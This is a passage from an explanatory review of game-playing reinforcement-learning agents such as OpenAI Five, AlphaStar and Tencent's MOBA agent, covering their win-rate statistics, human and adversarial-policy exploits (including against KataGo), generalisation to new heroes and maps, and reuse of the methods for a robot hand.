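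Some differences remained after the changes. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map and aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than a person. It also received some details that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon a visible enemy could attack again. After 50 games in an earlier round of testing, some players noticed that three accounts had played the same number of games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that recordings from these accounts showed actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person. DeepMind then used several accounts to make the final agent harder to identify.

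### Did faster agents play better?

DeepMind also trained agents with different action limits, in the same short Protoss-only tests it used to study the league. Halving the limit made almost no difference, with an Elo of 1,536 instead of 1,540. Much stricter limits made the agents far weaker. Doubling or removing the limit also lowered Elo, by more than 100 points. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting how they controlled units in combat instead of learning a variety of strategies.

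This weakens the idea that DeepMind could have made AlphaStar stronger just by letting it act faster. It does not settle the dispute over the December 2018 games, because the tests measured how agents trained under different limits performed against other agents. They did not measure whether a finished agent would still beat MaNa if slowed down. An agent allowed to act fast can learn worse strategy as a result and still beat people through speed.

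The camera had a clearer effect. Networks that had only imitated human games beat the built-in elite bot 96 per cent of the time when they could see the whole map, and 87 per cent with a camera. In DeepMind's internal tests in January, reinforcement learning had almost closed this gap. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. Fairness depends partly on what a match is meant to test. Unlimited speed is acceptable in a test of whether a machine can win, but a test of strategy has to remove as much of that advantage as possible.

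### What 2, 42 and 642,047 games can establish

A 2–0 win is weak evidence by itself. If OpenAI Five and OG had been equally strong, the agent would still have won both games a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true win rates that fit the result reasonably well. When an agent wins all n of its games, the exact method that Tencent used puts the lower end of the range at

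0.025^(1/n)

For two games this is 0.158, so the result is consistent with any true win rate from about 16 to 100 per cent. The table applies the same method to the other records.

| Record | Games won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| OpenAI Five against professional teams, October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| AlphaStar Final on Battle.net | 61 of 90 | 57% to 77% |
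| Tencent's agent against professional teams | 40 of 42 | 83.8% to 99.4% |
| Tencent's agent against top-ranked players | 627,280 of 642,047 | 97.66% to 97.74% |

OpenAI Five's twelve straight wins make it very unlikely that it beat OG by luck alone. But those wins came against four teams and with several versions of the agent, so they do not give the final version's win rate against OG. Tencent's 42 matches are better evidence about a single agent, and they show that it was much stronger than the professional teams it played under those conditions.

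The last interval is probably too narrow because the method assumes that matches are independent. People could play Tencent's agent repeatedly, and a player who has found a good strategy is likely to win again. A large number of matches also can't make up for the choice of opponents. The 642,047 matches give a very precise result for highly ranked members of the public, but the 42 matches are better evidence about professional teams.

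AlphaStar's 68 per cent win rate looks poor beside these figures because Battle.net matches players of similar strength, and a person with a stable rating there wins about half their games. The rating accounts for each opponent's strength, so it measures skill better than the win rate does. But under the formula Blizzard supplied, a rating based on 30 games is uncertain by roughly 250 points in either direction.

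The same formula predicts that, against a player with TLO's rating of 6,336, the final AlphaStar agent would win about 46 per cent of its games with Protoss, 31 per cent with Terran and 19 per cent with Zerg. The agent was better than nearly everyone who plays StarCraft II, but it would have been the underdog against TLO, a professional whom its predecessor had beaten 5–0. This fits researcher Dave Churchill's comment to Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

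None of these results shows that an agent is unbeatable, because a rare but effective strategy barely lowers the agent's average win rate. Suppose one strategy beats Tencent's agent every time, but people use it in only 1 per cent of matches. The agent would still win 97.7 per cent of all matches if it won 98.7 per cent of the rest. Another million matches against the same mix of players would narrow the confidence interval without changing the average.

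DeepMind's test design made such a weakness even harder to find. AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were facing it, so they could not study its earlier games or return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues chose anonymous play to get a stable estimate of the agent's strength. They note that this approach does not directly measure how well people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly.

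## Can a determined opponent find a way to beat them?

To find a weakness deliberately, a player has to know which opponent they are facing and play it many times. Players could do neither against AlphaStar, which played anonymously on Battle.net. Five days after the match against OG, OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for repeated play in a four-day event called OpenAI Five Arena.

### OpenAI Five against the public

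OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot had beaten several professionals, but Irpan recalls that visitors to The International who played an older version found all sorts of odd strategies that worked against it. Before Arena opened, OpenAI wrote that it had known this bot "would be exploitable through clever strategies" and did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that it won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 per cent, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. However, people abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some straight after a bad draft. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0 per cent. Most of the people who quit were probably losing, so the true win rate is likely between the two figures.

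The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *openais bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in dota 2* reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes. Most people who beat the agent were very good players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 people beat it. Their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and 63 per cent were in Immortal, the game's top rank.

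One team won ten games in a row. If it had been merely as good as OpenAI Five, with an even chance in each game, a given run of ten would have come out that way once in 1,024 attempts. The team used the same plan each time, which ONE Esports describes:

- Its heroes spread out, attacked buildings in separate lanes and avoided the large team fights at which OpenAI Five excelled.
- They killed the agent's creeps before these reached the base. Dota 2 makes buildings much tougher when attackers arrive without creeps, so the agent's heroes could do little damage there.
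- They used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and leave.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed, because the agent was slow to defend it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the agent's scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but thought the agent could still learn to handle invisibility.

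WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that the agent did not learn during the event, so a plan that worked once could work again. Players also traded ideas on Reddit and Discord. Even so, few teams won more than once. One team accounted for ten of the agent's 42 losses. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32, so they had at most four wins beyond one each. But Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three in a row, which would take six extra wins, so the published counts do not quite agree.

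According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG also tried to exploit the agent's supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play by opening with an unorthodox lineup, but lost. Afterwards their captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said he thought the agent had flaws in how it handled vision on the map. He said OG would surely take one game out of five and would start winning "very very reliably" over 50 games, but OG never played those games.

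### AlphaStar's defeats

In January 2019, MaNa beat the AlphaStar prototype that used a camera. He kept flying a transport with a few units to the edge of the agent's base. Each time, the agent pulled back its whole army instead of sending a small force, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could win. He was able to exploit the same weakness repeatedly within one game, but this was a single game against an early prototype, and he had no rematch to show that the trick would keep working.

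The final agents lost 29 of their 90 games on Battle.net. Vinyals and colleagues found that these results closely matched the win rates predicted by the rating formula. If ordinary players had known a trick for beating the agents, the agents would have lost unusually often to people with much lower ratings, and they did not. But the comparison can't reveal a trick that nobody had looked for, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing once players had identified the agents' accounts. As the paper acknowledges, anonymous games do not directly measure how exploitable the agents are under repeated play.

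ROA-Star, the later agent with more specialised exploiters, did face professionals in repeated games, and it won more than half of them.

### Seventeen strategies kept out of training

DeepMind also tested AlphaStar against opponents from outside its league. It chose 17 interesting strategies from human play, such as attacking early with defensive cannons or building flying units unusually soon, and trained an agent to follow each one. These validation agents came from a separate training run without exploiters, and the league never played them. As league training went on, the main agents did better against them. (The caption of the graph can be read as saying the opposite, but the text of the paper is clear.)

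This is limited evidence of generalisation to new opponents. The validation agents were new, but their strategies came from the same sort of human data that had shaped the main agents. The test also counted a validation agent as the winner only if it won more than 80 of 160 games, so a strategy that beat AlphaStar 45 per cent of the time would have counted as a success for AlphaStar. Most importantly, DeepMind fixed the 17 validation agents' strategies in advance, and none of them trained to find weaknesses in the finished main agents.

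### Opponents trained to beat one agent

An adversarial policy finds a way to beat a finished agent, called the victim. Researchers freeze the victim and train a new agent whose only task is to beat it. Because the victim no longer changes, it becomes part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the two agents can't go in circles adapting to each other's strategies. AlphaStar's main exploiters were also trained to beat particular agents, but those agents kept learning and could correct the weaknesses the exploiters found.

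A high win rate alone does not prove that an attacker has found a particular flaw. Rerun never trained against OpenAI Five, but beat it in over 98 per cent of games because it was a stronger player. The sign of such a flaw is a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and that third player beats the attacker.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019), which introduced the method, attacked simulated robots that wrestled or took penalty kicks. The robots had already trained by self-play against random older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, but this did not protect them.

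Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, extended the attack to StarCraft II. The earlier method trained the attacker to increase its own reward, on the assumption that this would hurt the victim. In StarCraft II, with shaped rewards, the assumption fails, since an attacker can earn points by gathering resources without affecting the victim at all. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the attacker to maximise the difference between the two players' expected rewards:

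V_attacker(s) − V_victim(s)

The attacker needed only to play against the victim and have access to the victim's rewards. It could not see the victim's observations or network. The new method won 98 per cent of games, compared with 31 per cent for the old one. A victim retrained against its attacker became more resistant. The result shows that the attack works in StarCraft II, but the victim was a much smaller system than AlphaStar, so the attack might not work against a league-trained agent.

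### Beating superhuman Go programs

The most thorough attacks are on Go programs. Go differs from the three video games in important ways, since it has no hidden information and its players take turns. But the programs that lost were far stronger than any human, so weak play can't explain their defeats.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. They trained an attacker from random parameters by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to later ones. Like KataGo, the attacker searched through possible moves, but it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, whose parameters it could not see.

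The first attacker used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against a version of KataGo patched with a hand-written rule against early passing.

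The researchers then attacked the patched version. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

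This attacker loses to amateurs at Go, but a Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others used it against several more Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

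### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting a Go program. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts a small share of training games from positions in which the ring attack is under way. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the victim to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

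| Defence | New attack | Positions the victim examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Trick that makes the victim give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Adjusted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, with more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
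| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adjusted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The two defences trained on attacks worked against those attacks. The vision transformer trained only on its own games, and when it examined 512 positions per move, it lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original ring attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the victim beat every earlier attacker, but small changes to the ring, which a human would handle just as easily, defeated it again. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the victim. The defences did make attacks harder, and that attacker's win rate fell to about 4 per cent when the victim examined 4,096 positions.

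These results are relevant to AlphaStar because its league also alternated between finding weaknesses and repairing them. Tseng and colleagues think a varied population of opponents might work better than their single line of attackers, and they name AlphaStar's league as one promising approach. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so their victim trained against only a few. AlphaStar's league ran nine exploiters at once and kept saved copies of them as opponents. Nobody has tested whether that was enough for AlphaStar to withstand a determined opponent.

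### Recent attacks in other games

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training more directly, in a fighting game. It compared several methods for training two-player agents, including a league and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a population by repeatedly adding a best response to the existing agents. The strongest agents from these methods were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained with PPO in single-player mode. However, an attacker trained with PPO still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. People also found that a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks won fairly consistently. The league therefore reduced the weakness but did not remove it, although it was a small experiment compared with AlphaStar's.

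Hidden information does not prevent such attacks either. *Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game in which players conceal their hands and decks, and its champion program, ByteRL, chooses cards with a trained network and no search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), Rubin repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL and reached a win rate of 90 per cent. He then attacked his own agent, which samples possible hands for the opponent and searches ahead:

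| Victim | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | About 50% | 90.1% |
| Search over 16 sampled worlds | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search over 64 sampled worlds | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The first two victims are equally strong in direct play, but the attacker's win rates against them differ by 28 points. The third is the strongest of the three but is easier to exploit than the second. An agent's results against ordinary opponents are therefore a poor guide to its results against a specialised one. Search made agents harder to exploit here, as it did in Go, but OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Tencent's agent all play without search once a match begins. Rubin gave the searching agents the opponent's list of cards in these tests, which may have made them look somewhat safer than they would be in normal play.

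There is also evidence that more self-play can make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game liar's poker. The attackers earned about one point per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, and less and less against later ones. They used small networks and a simple algorithm, so better attackers might have found weaknesses in the later versions.

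### What the rare losses mean

No one has published an adversarial attack on OpenAI Five, AlphaStar or Tencent's forty-hero agent. This is not evidence that they are robust, because training an attacker takes a very large number of games against a frozen copy of the agent, and outside researchers did not have copies.

OpenAI's Arena provides by far the best evidence from games against people. Thousands of teams tried to break the agent and the community catalogued its weaknesses, but Brockman was reassured that nobody found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots suffer from. The results support at least his claim about easy exploits. The winners were mostly experts, whereas the Go attacker could beat KataGo while playing worse than an amateur. If a simple trick had existed and spread through the forums, many more teams should have won repeatedly by the last day.

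Alternatively, hardly any team may have had time to search for a weakness. The average team played 2.3 games. If N0tail was right that a champion team would need about 50 games to start winning reliably, giving every team that much practice would have taken about 160,000 games, 22 times as many as Arena provided. KataGo's history also shows that a severe weakness can go unnoticed for a long time when people are playing a program normally or studying it to learn from it.

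The ten straight wins strongly support this second reading. They show that people could find at least one repeatable way to beat OpenAI Five within four days, while the agent's overall win rate barely moved. It is unclear how much of that team's success came from its plan and how much from its players' skill, because no one tested the same plan with other teams. Players could also have used a repeatable strategy in some of the 14,767 games that Tencent's agent lost in its public event.

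OpenAI could have settled more of this question itself. The main Go attack used 14 per cent as much computation as its victim. The same proportion for OpenAI Five would have been about 108 petaflop/s-days, less than the 150 the company used to train Rerun a month after Arena.

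## Do the agents cope with heroes, maps, rules and teammates they did not train with?

A new hero, map, rule or teammate changes the game itself, unlike the attacks in the previous section, which changed only how an opponent played. An agent may have practised with the change in training, may play well at the first attempt, or may recover after further training. Most of the published evidence on the three agents concerns practice or recovery. On first attempts, the agents have mostly played badly, apart from some encouraging games with human teammates.

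### Larger hero pools

Berner and colleagues trained Dota 2 agents with hero pools of several sizes, up to 80, and compared their early progress in matches that used only the five heroes in the smallest pool. The agent with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of the agent with the usual 17. The team estimated that a full training run with 80 heroes would take about 20 per cent longer, although a speed of 0.8 means 25 per cent.

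This slowdown is much smaller than the drop in practice with each hero. Each hero fills one place in 17 with the smaller pool and one in 80 with the larger, so the agent trained on the larger pool had about a fifth as much practice with each test hero. If skill with one hero did not help with another, that agent would have learned about a fifth as fast. Most of what an agent learns early must therefore carry over between heroes.

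OpenAI reports that going from 5 to 18 heroes barely slowed its main agent's training. After The International in August 2018, the team spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25. With those heroes, the agent reached a matchmaking rating of about 5,000, around the 95th percentile of Dota 2 players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG.

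*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites this episode as an example of "learning collapse", a stronger term than OpenAI's description of slow progress. Tencent's own baseline failed more clearly, never reaching its target with forty heroes.

These findings can all be true because an agent can learn quickly at first and stall later. A beginner needs skills that are much the same for every hero, such as collecting gold and staying away from enemy towers, while a professional has to know what a particular hero can do beside four others and against five more. The 80-hero test covered only early training, while OpenAI's 25-hero agent and Tencent's baseline fell short of a professional standard. The 80-hero test also measured play with only five heroes, so it gave no direct evidence of how well the agent played the other 75.

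The 80-hero agent also started differently, learning all its heroes at once against equally inexperienced copies of itself. OpenAI's main agent had to learn new heroes in matches full of heroes it already played well. With a new hero, it may lose whatever it tries and so learn little. OpenAI compared this to a person learning a new hero "when everyone else has mastered theirs". It also suspected that the network was too small, or that new heroes needed different matchmaking, but it had not investigated.

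None of these agents played a hero it had not trained with, but some faced new combinations of heroes. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice equal roughly 500 million 45-minute matches, enough to play each of the 4.9 million lineups in its pool about a hundred times. Tencent's agent trained on forty heroes, which allow 213 billion lineups, far more than it could have played. Nearly all of its 42 matches against professionals must therefore have used a lineup that was new to it, and it won 40 of them. This is strong evidence that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar heroes.

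OpenAI Five was not equally good with every hero it trained on. It had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker, and did worse with him in training, so its drafting program gave him a low value.

### What OpenAI randomised, and why

OpenAI varied many features of its training matches at random:

| Feature | Variation in training |
|---|---|
| Heroes' starting condition | Small changes to level, gold, armour, speed and other attributes |
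| Lineup | Heroes drawn at random from the pool |
| Items | Some items swapped, added or removed from each hero's standard list |
| Roshan's health | Anywhere from zero to the full amount |
| Lanes | Each hero assigned to some of the map's three main paths, with a penalty for leaving them |

Berner and colleagues varied the game during training to prepare the agent for the variety of human play and to help it explore. Robotics researchers similarly vary a simulator so that a robot can later cope with the real world. Roshan, the powerful neutral monster, shows why exploration needed help. He easily kills a weak team, so an agent that meets him early learns to stay away, and by the time it is strong enough to win the fight, it has stopped trying. If Roshan sometimes has very little health, even a weak agent can kill him and discover the reward.

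At one stage the agents moved around as a group of five and fought anyone they met on a single lane, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere. The team added lane assignments to break this habit, though they made little difference in a later comparison.

Randomising items usually made a training opponent weaker than normal, because OpenAI had chosen the standard lists carefully, whereas a person who buys something unusual may have a good reason. The agent still played well against people with a wide variety of items.

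Randomisation of this kind lets an agent practise in a wider range of situations. It may also help in situations outside that range, but beating people who bought unusual items is only weak evidence of this, because the agent had trained against many unusual sets of items.

### New maps and new versions

Blizzard changed the maps used for ranked StarCraft II games a few weeks before AlphaStar's final test. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain the agents and played only on the four maps that stayed in the new pool of seven. Human players can also exclude maps as long as they keep at least four, so this gave AlphaStar no unusual privilege. But DeepMind missed a chance to compare AlphaStar with the thousands of people learning the three new maps, and AlphaStar's rating does not measure how well it would have played on them.

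The agents coped with small differences between versions of the game. The human replays came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, and the test used version 4.9.3. Strategies learned from the older replays and refined in the league still worked well enough to earn a Grandmaster rating.

OpenAI could not avoid changes in the same way, because it wanted to play professionals on the latest version of Dota 2. Three major versions appeared while OpenAI Five was training:

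| Adopted | Version | Changes | First listed matches on that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | 7.19 | New items and abilities | Lost both games at The International, 22–23 August |
| 20 December 2018 | 7.20 | New items, an extra item slot and a changed map | Won two games against SG Esports, 16 January |
| 5 April 2019 | 7.21 | New items and abilities | Beat OG 2–0, 13 April |

Berner and colleagues found that after surgery, the old policy usually played each new version well enough to adapt smoothly. The agent practised on each version for days or weeks before the matches in the table, so those matches are evidence of recovery after a change. Eight days of practice was enough before the match against OG, which is quick for a ten-month project, but at OpenAI's average rate of 250 years of play per day it amounts to about 2,000 years of Dota 2.

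Changes to the game seem to have hindered OpenAI Five. OpenAI dropped the hero Lich from its pool after version 7.20 significantly altered his abilities. Rerun, which did not have to adapt to such changes, also became stronger than OpenAI Five.

OpenAI's skill ratings also suggest that an agent that could not retrain would lose some of its skill when the rules changed, though they don't show how much. Berner and colleagues rated every past version of the agent on the final version of the game, which put the older ones at a disadvantage. The rating curve bends upwards around the time the agent moved to game version 7.20 and gained control of buyback. They think the mismatch between old agents and new rules helps explain the bend.

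### Changing one hero at a time

Wei and colleagues directly tested a policy's first attempts with new heroes in one-against-one Honor of Kings. They trained the policy to control the hero Diaochan against another Diaochan, controlled by the game's hand-written program, which plays at about the level of a human beginner. They then changed one hero at a time and played 98 matches under each condition, without training the policy further.

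The policy won about 90 per cent of its matches on the hero pairing it had trained on. Its win rate fell sharply when the opponent controlled other heroes, and it won no matches against some of them, including Pei Qinhu and Shangguan Wan'er. The results were similar when the opponent kept the same hero and the policy had to control a new one, and it won no matches with either of those two heroes.

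An unfamiliar hero is an obstacle because it changes both the controls and the inputs. Part of the observation describes skills that belong to a single hero, so a policy trained only with Diaochan cannot have learned what those inputs mean for other heroes.

Training with a few heroes improved results with others. Wei and colleagues trained a second policy against five opponents and tested it against all twenty, so fifteen were new. They trained another policy to control five heroes and tested it controlling all twenty. They report improvements over the single-pairing policy across the tests, and distilling five separately trained policies into one had a similar effect. The choice of training hero also mattered, and of the five they tried individually, Buzhihuowu gave the best results when the policy then controlled other heroes.

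Some of the low win rates may reflect difficult matchups rather than unfamiliar ones, since certain heroes are strong against Diaochan. But the gains from broader training suggest that unfamiliarity was at least part of the problem. The policies also came from far smaller projects than Tencent's forty-hero agent and were trained with less variety, whereas Tencent's agent had practised with every hero it used.

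A policy can also become too specialised to one opponent. In another test, Wei and colleagues trained a policy, A, against the hand-written program, then trained a second policy, B, only against a frozen copy of A. B won every match against A, but against the program it won 81 per cent on average, compared with 91 per cent for A. B's results against the program also varied more, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points compared with 3 for A.

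### Learning from recorded matches

*Hokoff* examines similar questions for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains only on recorded matches, as in *AlphaStar Unplugged*. Trained agents of various strengths produced the recordings, usually 1,000 matches per set. The project tested five learning methods in one-against-one games and six in three-against-three games.

In one experiment, the recordings contained only a default hero or team, and the tests drew heroes at random from a larger set that included the defaults. The table shows the best result from any method in this experiment, the best result when the recordings covered the whole set, and the win rate of the agents that made those recordings.

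| Test | Agents in the recordings | Best method, default heroes only | Best method, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one, controlling varied heroes | 23% | 8% | 11% |
| One against one, facing varied heroes | 77% | 58% | 65% |
| Three against three, controlling varied heroes | 74% | 20% | 59% |
| Three against three, facing varied heroes | 26% | 21% | 12% |

The win rates in the other columns need to be compared with those in the first, because the varied opponents were easier to beat. The agents in the recordings won 77 per cent of their matches against these opponents. A method's win rate of 58 per cent in the same matches is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, even though no method won more than 33 per cent against the default hero.

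The methods learned almost nothing that they could use with a new hero, despite the 8 per cent win rate in the first row. The set has five heroes, so the default hero, Luban, should appear in about a fifth of the matches. A policy that won about a third of its matches with Luban and none with the other four heroes would win nearly 7 per cent overall.

Including the new heroes in the recordings gave mixed results. It nearly tripled the best win rate when the agent controlled varied teams of three. In one-against-one games it added only three percentage points, so the methods also struggled to learn several heroes from the data they had. The best win rate fell when the agent played against varied teams of three, perhaps partly because adding variety to a fixed amount of data leaves fewer examples of each case.

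*Hokoff* also tested methods against opponents of unfamiliar strength. The most successful one-against-one method, which treats the parts of an action as separate cooperating agents, learned from recordings of matches against opponents at levels 0, 2 and 4. Against a level-1 opponent, which falls between those levels, it won 32 per cent of its matches, about the same as when it had learned from matches against level 1 itself. Against a level-5 opponent, stronger than any in its data, it won 8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent after learning from matches against level 5. Most of the other methods did worse in both tests than when they had learned from matches against the level they faced.

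A thousand matches is tiny compared with the practice the large self-play agents received. These results show what methods of the time could learn from limited recordings, but they give little evidence of how Tencent's own agents would have handled a new hero.

### Winning without looking

Agents may need even less understanding to do well under fixed conditions than these benchmarks suggest. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a popular set of 14 small battles in StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. By 2022, several methods were winning nearly every battle.

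In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the elapsed time and which unit they controlled, so they could not see enemies or teammates. On several maps, these policies won as often as policies with the normal observations. On some harder maps, they did worse but still won often. They failed completely on only four of the 14 maps.

This was possible because each battle starts with the same units in the same places and then unfolds in nearly the same way. If nothing varies, a fixed list of actions can be as good as any other policy. The agent can walk left for two seconds and then attack unit three, without checking whether unit three is there. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained agent's value estimates from the time alone. In all but one of the scenarios they examined, the typical error was less than 12 per cent of the average estimate.

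SMACv2, the replacement for the SMAC benchmark, draws the units and starting positions at random for every battle. Policies that received no observations failed on every map. Established methods won roughly half the battles between equal teams and very few when 20 units faced 23. The program draws test battles with the same probabilities as training battles, so agents face new battles but no new types of unit.

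AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could not have beaten people with a fixed list of actions, because their opponents made different choices in every match. The finding matters more for the many papers that used SMAC to compare methods. A method may have reached a near-perfect score on SMAC without learning to respond to its teammates' actions.

In a harder version of SMACv2, only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it, so its teammates have to work out where the enemy is from that unit's behaviour, even at close range. Methods that nearly solved some of these battles with normal vision achieved only modest win rates under this restriction. OpenAI Five never faced this problem, since a Dota 2 team shares everything its members see.

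### Playing beside people

At the finals in April 2019, OpenAI showed that OpenAI Five could also play with human teammates, although it had not been trained to do so. The company had considered a cooperative match at The International the year before but had assumed that the agent would need special preparation.

Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported, learned from the agent and generally had fun. The commentator Sheever recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to a hero the agent controlled. The sacrifice is consistent with the agent's training, in which heroes shared all rewards and so had no selfish reason to protect themselves at a teammate's expense.

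This was a first attempt under new conditions, and the agent's play clearly did not collapse. But OpenAI reports impressions and no win rates. An enjoyable teammate may still be less useful than another person, and a strong agent could win games for its team without cooperating well. A fairer test would pair the same people with either an agent or a skilled human, against the same opponents, and compare win rates.

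OpenAI Five played differently from humans, which gave reason to expect friction when they shared a team. Human teams usually assign each hero to an area of the map and seldom change this, whereas OpenAI Five moved its heroes around much more. It also used items and powerful abilities readily, while people tend to save them for a better moment. Berner and colleagues describe these as differences in style. The differences did no harm when all five heroes played the same way, but a person expecting help in one lane could find that the agent had already left.

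*Hokoff* includes a small test of a related problem, learning from teams whose members differ in skill. In some of its three-against-three recordings, a weaker agent controlled one hero on each team. The best method trained on these recordings won 33 per cent of its games, compared with 48 per cent after training on ordinary teams and 57 per cent after training on teams with a stronger agent in place of the weaker one. The teams were evenly matched in all three sets of recordings, so the differences did not come from one side winning more often. They may come partly from the quality of play that the methods had to imitate, as well as from the difficulty of cooperating.

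Li and colleagues list players dropping out and long waits for a match among the reasons that games use artificial teammates. Tencent's preliminary agent for replacing disconnected players has to take over a hero in the middle of a match, with items that somebody else chose, alongside up to four people it has never played with.

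## Have the training methods worked on problems outside these games?

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Tencent's forty-hero agent each played a single game, and none of the three papers reports any other use of the finished network. Other researchers could instead reuse the training methods, including the update rules, the software that ran them on thousands of machines, and the ways of choosing what an agent practises.

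### What the developers claimed

Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous environment with two opposing teams and zero-sum rewards, if hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. That would cover many games, but it excludes problems in which both sides can gain and problems that cannot be simulated at that scale. The hypothesis also omits the hand-written shaped rewards, which experts would probably have to write anew for each environment.

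DeepMind was more specific. Vinyals and colleagues went through AlphaStar part by part:

| Part of AlphaStar | Where DeepMind expected it to work |
|---|---|
| Network components | Any problem whose observations combine images, lists and sets |
| Actions built up from parts | Any problem whose actions are functions with arguments of set types |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Any reinforcement learning problem |
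| League and choice of opponents | Any problem with several players |
| Imitation | Only problems with a large supply of human demonstrations |
| Strategy summary, z | Many problems, but someone who knows the field must decide what it records |

The last two rows matter most because AlphaStar depended heavily on human data. The parts of its training that are hardest to apply to other problems were therefore the ones it needed most.

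The paper also says that personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics resemble StarCraft II because they also require quick decisions from incomplete information. This is an argument from similarity, and DeepMind did not test it on any of these problems. Tencent claimed less in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the method as applicable to similar multiplayer settings and expresses a hope that it will inspire work on problems such as robots' real-time decisions.

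### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

The clearest example of reuse is OpenAI's own work on robot hands. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used PPO and Rapid, the distributed training system behind OpenAI Five, to train a policy to manipulate a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), an earlier project that trained the hand to turn a block had used the same implementation of PPO.

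Much of the design was similar to that of the Dota 2 system. The policy had an LSTM, and it split each action into parts, choosing one of 11 movements for each of 20 joints. It therefore needed only 220 outputs to represent about 7 × 10^20 combinations. The reward was shaped, with points for moving closer to the goal, 5 more for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. But the hand had no opponent, so the project did not test self-play.

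All the practice took place in simulation, on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It totalled about 13,000 simulated years over several months. No simulator behaves exactly like a real hand and cube, so OpenAI varied friction, gravity, delays and many other properties, much as it had varied heroes' items and health in Dota 2.

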